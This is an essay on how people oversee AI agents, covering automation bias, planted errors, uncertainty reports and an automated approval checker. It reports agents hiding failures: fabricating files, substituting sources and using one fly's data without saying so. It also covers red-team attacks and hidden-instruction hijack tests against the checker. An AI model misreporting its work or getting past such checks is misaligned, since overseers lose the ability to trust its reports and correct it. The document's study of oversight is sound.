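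This doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice images right against the public's 52%. The adjustment accounts for both, but people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways from people who don't. AI had also become much more familiar between 2022 and 2025.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The analysis includes 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 519 in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier images each, with advice on about 44% of them). It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The experiment is better evidence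 about following bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

Participants also lost little by rejecting advice and relying on their own judgement, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Advice that is right about half the time is useless when there are only two possible answers, though the participants didn't know it was that unreliable.

Evidence from hospitals shows more strongly that people use good advice badly. Alex Moehring and colleagues studied hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton, radiologists with the AI's help did no better on average than those without it. The assisted radiologists gave the AI's predictions some weight, but too little. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it often used the same information they did.

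In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) also found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they doubted the AI. Yet the same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Less effort alone therefore doesn't show that a supervisor over-trusts an AI, because she may still be giving its answer too little weight.

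### When human correction makes results worse

When an AI is more accurate than a person, adding the person often lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This comparison is demanding because a team that does better than the person but worse than the AI counts as a failure.

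A careful supervisor can add more errors than she fixes. Suppose an agent gets 99% of 1,000 tasks right. Its supervisor corrects 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly changes 2% of the 990 correct results, which adds about 20 new errors. The final work then contains about 22 errors instead of 10.

If f is the share of correct results that she spoils, her corrections reduce the number of errors only when

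p × d > (1 − p) × f.

For her checking to help, she must spoil fewer than about 0.8% of the 99% agent's correct results. The limit is 4.2% for an agent that is right 95% of the time, and 0.08% for one that is right 99.9% of the time. So a supervisor who checks exactly as well as before can go from helping to doing harm because the agent improved.

*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a related result by Zhong (2025) on how to order the people and machines who handle a decision. Each is scored by its chance of correcting an existing error divided by its chance of introducing a new one. In the simple decisions Zhong models, those with higher scores should go later. The paper says a person should probably still go last for now, but that this depends on the scores, not on a general rule that people should have the final say.

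Agarwal and colleagues find that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The policy works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If an agent reported silent failures as successes, its supervisor would not be given those cases to check.

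A developer can also run a test or ask for evidence before she replaces the agent's answer with her own, which people in many of these experiments couldn't do. If the agent's database command is correct, pausing it for two minutes to check loses only those two minutes, while rewriting it from memory could introduce an error.

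## What keeps trust in line with an agent's reliability?

Letting supervisors experience failures in training had a clear effect in at least one experiment, but it seems to prepare them only for the kind of failure they have met. Planting errors, or making people decide before they see the machine's answer, can keep them checking but may not make their trust more accurate. An agent could also help by reporting what it did not verify. There is less agreement on whether people should keep approving an agent's routine actions.

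### Failures in training

A supervisor who has never seen a system fail knows only from other people that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about a system's failures with letting them experience failures first-hand. They had 24 engineering students run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and later excluded one who did not follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair.

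The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid caught all ten faults for half the students and missed two for the other half. The experimenter then told the second group how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen misses had also looked up more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

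When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups hardly differed, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Training therefore helps mostly with catching the first failure, which matters a great deal if that failure does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of last year's invoices.

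Training on faults the aid had missed did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with similar numbers in both groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch more closely for faults the aid had failed to report.

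If this carries over to agents, a developer who has practised spotting dangerous commands may still overlook missing invoices, so she would need to practise spotting both.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment partly supports this, because a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The review's finding that practice alone doesn't remove complacency is weaker evidence against training people on an aid's failures, because practice with a working aid differs from practice with one that fails.

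The experiment was small, and the test came on the same day as the training. The effect might fade after months without a failure. The aid used in training also missed a fifth of the faults, and someone who learned to expect that rate would trust an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks far too little. Training that exposes people to failures should probably also tell them how often the agent actually fails.

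It may also help to tell supervisors where an agent fails. The students heard only that failures might occur. A warning that the agent often drops foreign-currency invoices would help the developer decide which of her tasks to check. Such a warning takes seconds to read, but someone has to find the weak spots first, and a new version of the agent may have different ones. Warnings may also not be enough by themselves. In the Volvo study, telling drivers about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes.

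### Planted errors

An agent's errors remain rare in daily work even after people are trained, and people miss more of what they rarely see. Airport security deals with rare threats by adding fake ones. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration plan to show baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other items at random and record their responses. Officials hoped this would make screeners more diligent.

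Planted images raise the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to CASRA's security research newsletter, *Science Security* (2021). If screeners behave like the people in Wolfe's laboratory searches, this increase should help somewhat, but they would still miss many targets.

Planting images doesn't stop performance from falling over a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study of airport screeners' responses to planted images. When the workload was high, the share of items they detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. The study had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show how much planting helped.

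For agents, the greater benefit of planted errors may be that they measure how much a supervisor misses. In an earlier example, an agent got 5% of its tasks wrong, and its supervisor noticed 40% of the errors and believed the rate was 2%. Suppose her company plants 20 errors and she finds 8. She now knows that she catches about 40%, so she can correct her estimate:

0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, or 5%.

This corrects her belief about the agent, which more months of watching it in the same way would not do.

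The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find and she catches 16 of the 20, she will estimate an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. This is a serious problem with silent failures, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A supervisor who finds 8 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 19% to 64%, so the agent's error rate could be between about 3% and 10%. Her company could pool the results of several supervisors, but their average detection rate might differ from hers.

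Planting errors has other drawbacks. Someone has to invent the errors and remove the ones she misses before they reach the billing system. If the agent makes two errors in 1,000 tasks and the company plants 20, she will also spend much more time on planted errors than on real ones.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose using planted errors to decide when a supervisor needs a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the same data to judge the supervisor's performance.

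### Deciding before seeing the answer

A supervisor can look at every result and still check it superficially, because agreeing with an answer on the screen is easier than working one out. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think for themselves. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons.

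Some people had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their choice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers compared these people with two groups who saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. One of those groups also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with the designs meant to make them think, but they still followed some in cases where they would have done better without the AI. The comparison pools all three designs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deciding first.

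People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort. If a company introduced something similar, its developers might look for a way to turn it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

Deciding first doesn't by itself keep trust accurate. In the speed-dating, coloured-squares and aircraft experiments described earlier, people also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but they could still be swayed by an accuracy figure, a good start or wrong advice. Committing to an answer may also make people stick to it when the machine is right, in which case they would trust the machine too little.

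The developer can't easily reach her own answer first on a whole database migration, since doing the migration herself would defeat the purpose of using an agent. But before she reads the agent's report, she can write down how many invoices there should be and what they should add up to. If she expects 10,000 and the agent reports 9,400, she knows to look for the missing 600.

That takes a few minutes for each migration. A 30-second wait before each of a hundred approvals would add up to 50 minutes, so it makes sense only for a few important actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest stopping an agent for explicit verification before consequential steps and letting people review other related changes in batches.

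### Deliberate imperfection

A person learns a colleague's weaknesses by working with them. In *“Good Enough” Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, Rodriguez (2023) asks whether an AI that presents itself as imperfect could help people trust it accurately in the same way. However, the experiments made the systems worse rather than only making them look imperfect.

In one experiment, 526 people used a film recommender, and in another, 529 played a game in which an adviser told them which dish to order. Rodriguez tested what they knew about the films or the game before and after. When the only change was a less reliable system, people learned less from it.

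Rodriguez argues in the dissertation that lower reliability can help when a system also explains itself or lets people adjust it, because those features encourage over-trust. The evidence is mixed. Rodriguez tested explanations, adjustable settings and both together. Lower reliability went with better learning in two of these three cases in the film experiment, but in only one in the game experiment. In both experiments, people learned most from the reliable system with neither feature. Knowledge of films is also a rather indirect measure of trust.

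In a later experiment, 119 people decided whether to send or reject packages, with advice from four robots that were right 100%, 91%, 75% and 50% of the time. The 91% robot raised one false alarm and missed one bad package. Rodriguez reports that the single false alarm made people much less willing to act on its warnings. But at the end, they ranked it about equal to the perfect robot. A visible mistake evidently changed people's actions more than their overall opinion of the robot.

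People also made better decisions with the more reliable robots, which is the main objection to making an agent worse on purpose. Suppose a company lowers an agent's reliability from 99% to 98% to keep its supervisor alert. The agent now makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks instead of 10. The supervisor has to catch more than half of those errors for the company to do better than it would with the 99% agent and no supervisor.

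Rodriguez suggests training people with deliberately imperfect agents to prepare them to work better with AI on real tasks. This is much like the failure training in the spacecraft experiment, and it keeps the extra errors out of real invoices.

### What the agent reports

An agent can reveal its limits without making extra mistakes by reporting what it is unsure of and what it has not checked. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty. These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave and aren't evidence that their agents do so.

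An agent's output can hide its mistakes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

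That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the laboratory's accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the results. They would have known sooner if the agent had included a line in its report stating that the figures came from a single fly.

Such statements could help a developer check only the tasks where a check is worth its cost. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 2% of its tasks wrong, marks 100 of 1,000 tasks as unverified, and 16 of its 20 errors are among them. Each check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $500. Checking only the 100 marked tasks costs $200 and prevents $6,400 of losses on average. The other 900 tasks have an error rate of 0.44%, below the 0.5% at which a check pays for itself, so the developer is right to skip them.

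If the agent marked 100 tasks at random instead, those tasks would contain only about 2 errors. A developer who checked only those would miss the other 18. After the cost of checking, she would save her company about $600, compared with $6,000 if she checked everything. A statement of uncertainty therefore helps only if it appears mostly where the errors are, and it can do harm if it leads people to ignore everything else.

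Agents don't always report their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid them by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't reach or making up files. A company can test for this by asking an agent to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. The company can also compare an agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did.

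They also warn that training could make agents' reports less honest. If companies train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents will learn to write confident summaries rather than careful ones. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

Few people would read a complete log, so it is not a substitute for a good report. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while working together on one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is not a reliable substitute either, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

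Even an accurate statement of uncertainty may not change what people do. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think reduced over-reliance more than ordinary designs, which included showing the AI's confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin found that people did not reliably follow a more confident model more often. An agent's uncertainty may matter more if it changes what the agent does next. For example, an agent that can't tell what a folder contains could stop and ask before deleting it, instead of mentioning the doubt in its closing summary.

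### Redesign human approval or replace it?

All of these remedies assume that a person keeps supervising the agent. Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face and one at Data & Society, want to make it easier to supervise well. They argue that today's agents weaken people's ability to supervise, because people stop paying attention when they approve so many actions, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

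They want developers to build agents that make people think at important moments. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also make sure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from its approval.

The evidence for these measures comes from earlier research on automation, human-computer interaction and medicine. The paper reports no new experiment, so it can't show how well the measures work for agents, alone or together. Its authors accept that people may dislike some of them.

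Passi and Singh similarly conclude that a supervisor can step in effectively only if she knows what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and has enough control over it. They want developers and employers to provide these conditions instead of leaving the whole burden to the user. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Their case studies show how supervision can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether their recommendations would prevent it. Samir Passi worked on both publications, so their agreement is not independent support.

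One of their examples shows a well-designed check. To test whether an analysis of a walking fly was sound, a researcher plotted the positions of its left and right front legs. The legs alternate as a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. A glance at the plot shows whether the analysis still matches how a fly walks.

Some errors don't show up in the plot. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look right. A supervisor who trusts the quick check needs to know which errors it can't reveal.

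Anthropic has automated most routine approvals. In October 2026, the company announced that its automated checker would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code again prompts the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

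Anthropic has more direct evidence than its critics, including the study in which the checker stopped 89% of dangerous commands while the testers stopped 13.6%. It also hired outside companies to attack the checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

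Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the checker on. But only 0.09% succeeded even with all permission checks off (about two in 2,160, if each model faced every attempt), so the test can't show much about what the checker adds.

The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, for properties that require no judgement, and Anthropic keeps people for the most serious decisions. They differ over the many actions in between, such as a command that may or may not go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's results show that people are poor at approving these actions with current prompts, but not how well they would do with better prompts, fewer of them and regular breaks. Neither side reports a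 trial comparing such a design with the checker.

Anthropic's advice also depends on people still being able to review high-stakes changes carefully and accurately once they no longer review routine ones. A developer who sees few prompts may read each more carefully, but the people in Yan's experiment who answered fewer prompts did not do better. The developer may also be out of practice, so the regular unassisted work that Mitchell and colleagues propose might most help people who hand routine approvals to a checker.

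### Trusting the checker

An automated checker can shift over-trust from the agent to the checker. A developer sees the actions it blocks, but she notices a dangerous action it allowed only if something visibly breaks. Its record will therefore look better to her than it is. If it stops 89% of dangerous commands and she believes it stops 99%, 11 in 100 will get through when she expects 1.

She may still be safer than before. In Anthropic's study, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the checker did. If that held in her work, switching to the checker and giving the agent more freedom would leave her worse off only if the agent then proposed more than about eight times as many dangerous commands as before.

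Some increase is likely, because Anthropic advertises longer unattended work as a benefit. It reports that company users of the checker complete about 25% more proposed code changes. That is far below an eightfold increase, though the amount of work is a poor measure of its danger. The margin also depends on how badly the testers did. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action stopped slightly more of the agent's overreach than the automated reviewer did, which leaves no margin.

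A checker is at least easier to test than a person, because a company can give it thousands of planted commands without tiring it. Making the tests realistic is still difficult. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate comes from attacks designed to beat the checker and is not the rate for ordinary use.

The checker also looks only for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It does not check whether the finished work is correct. If it blocks nothing all afternoon, the developer has some reason to believe that the agent deleted nothing important, but she still has to count the foreign-currency invoices to find out whether they are in the new database.
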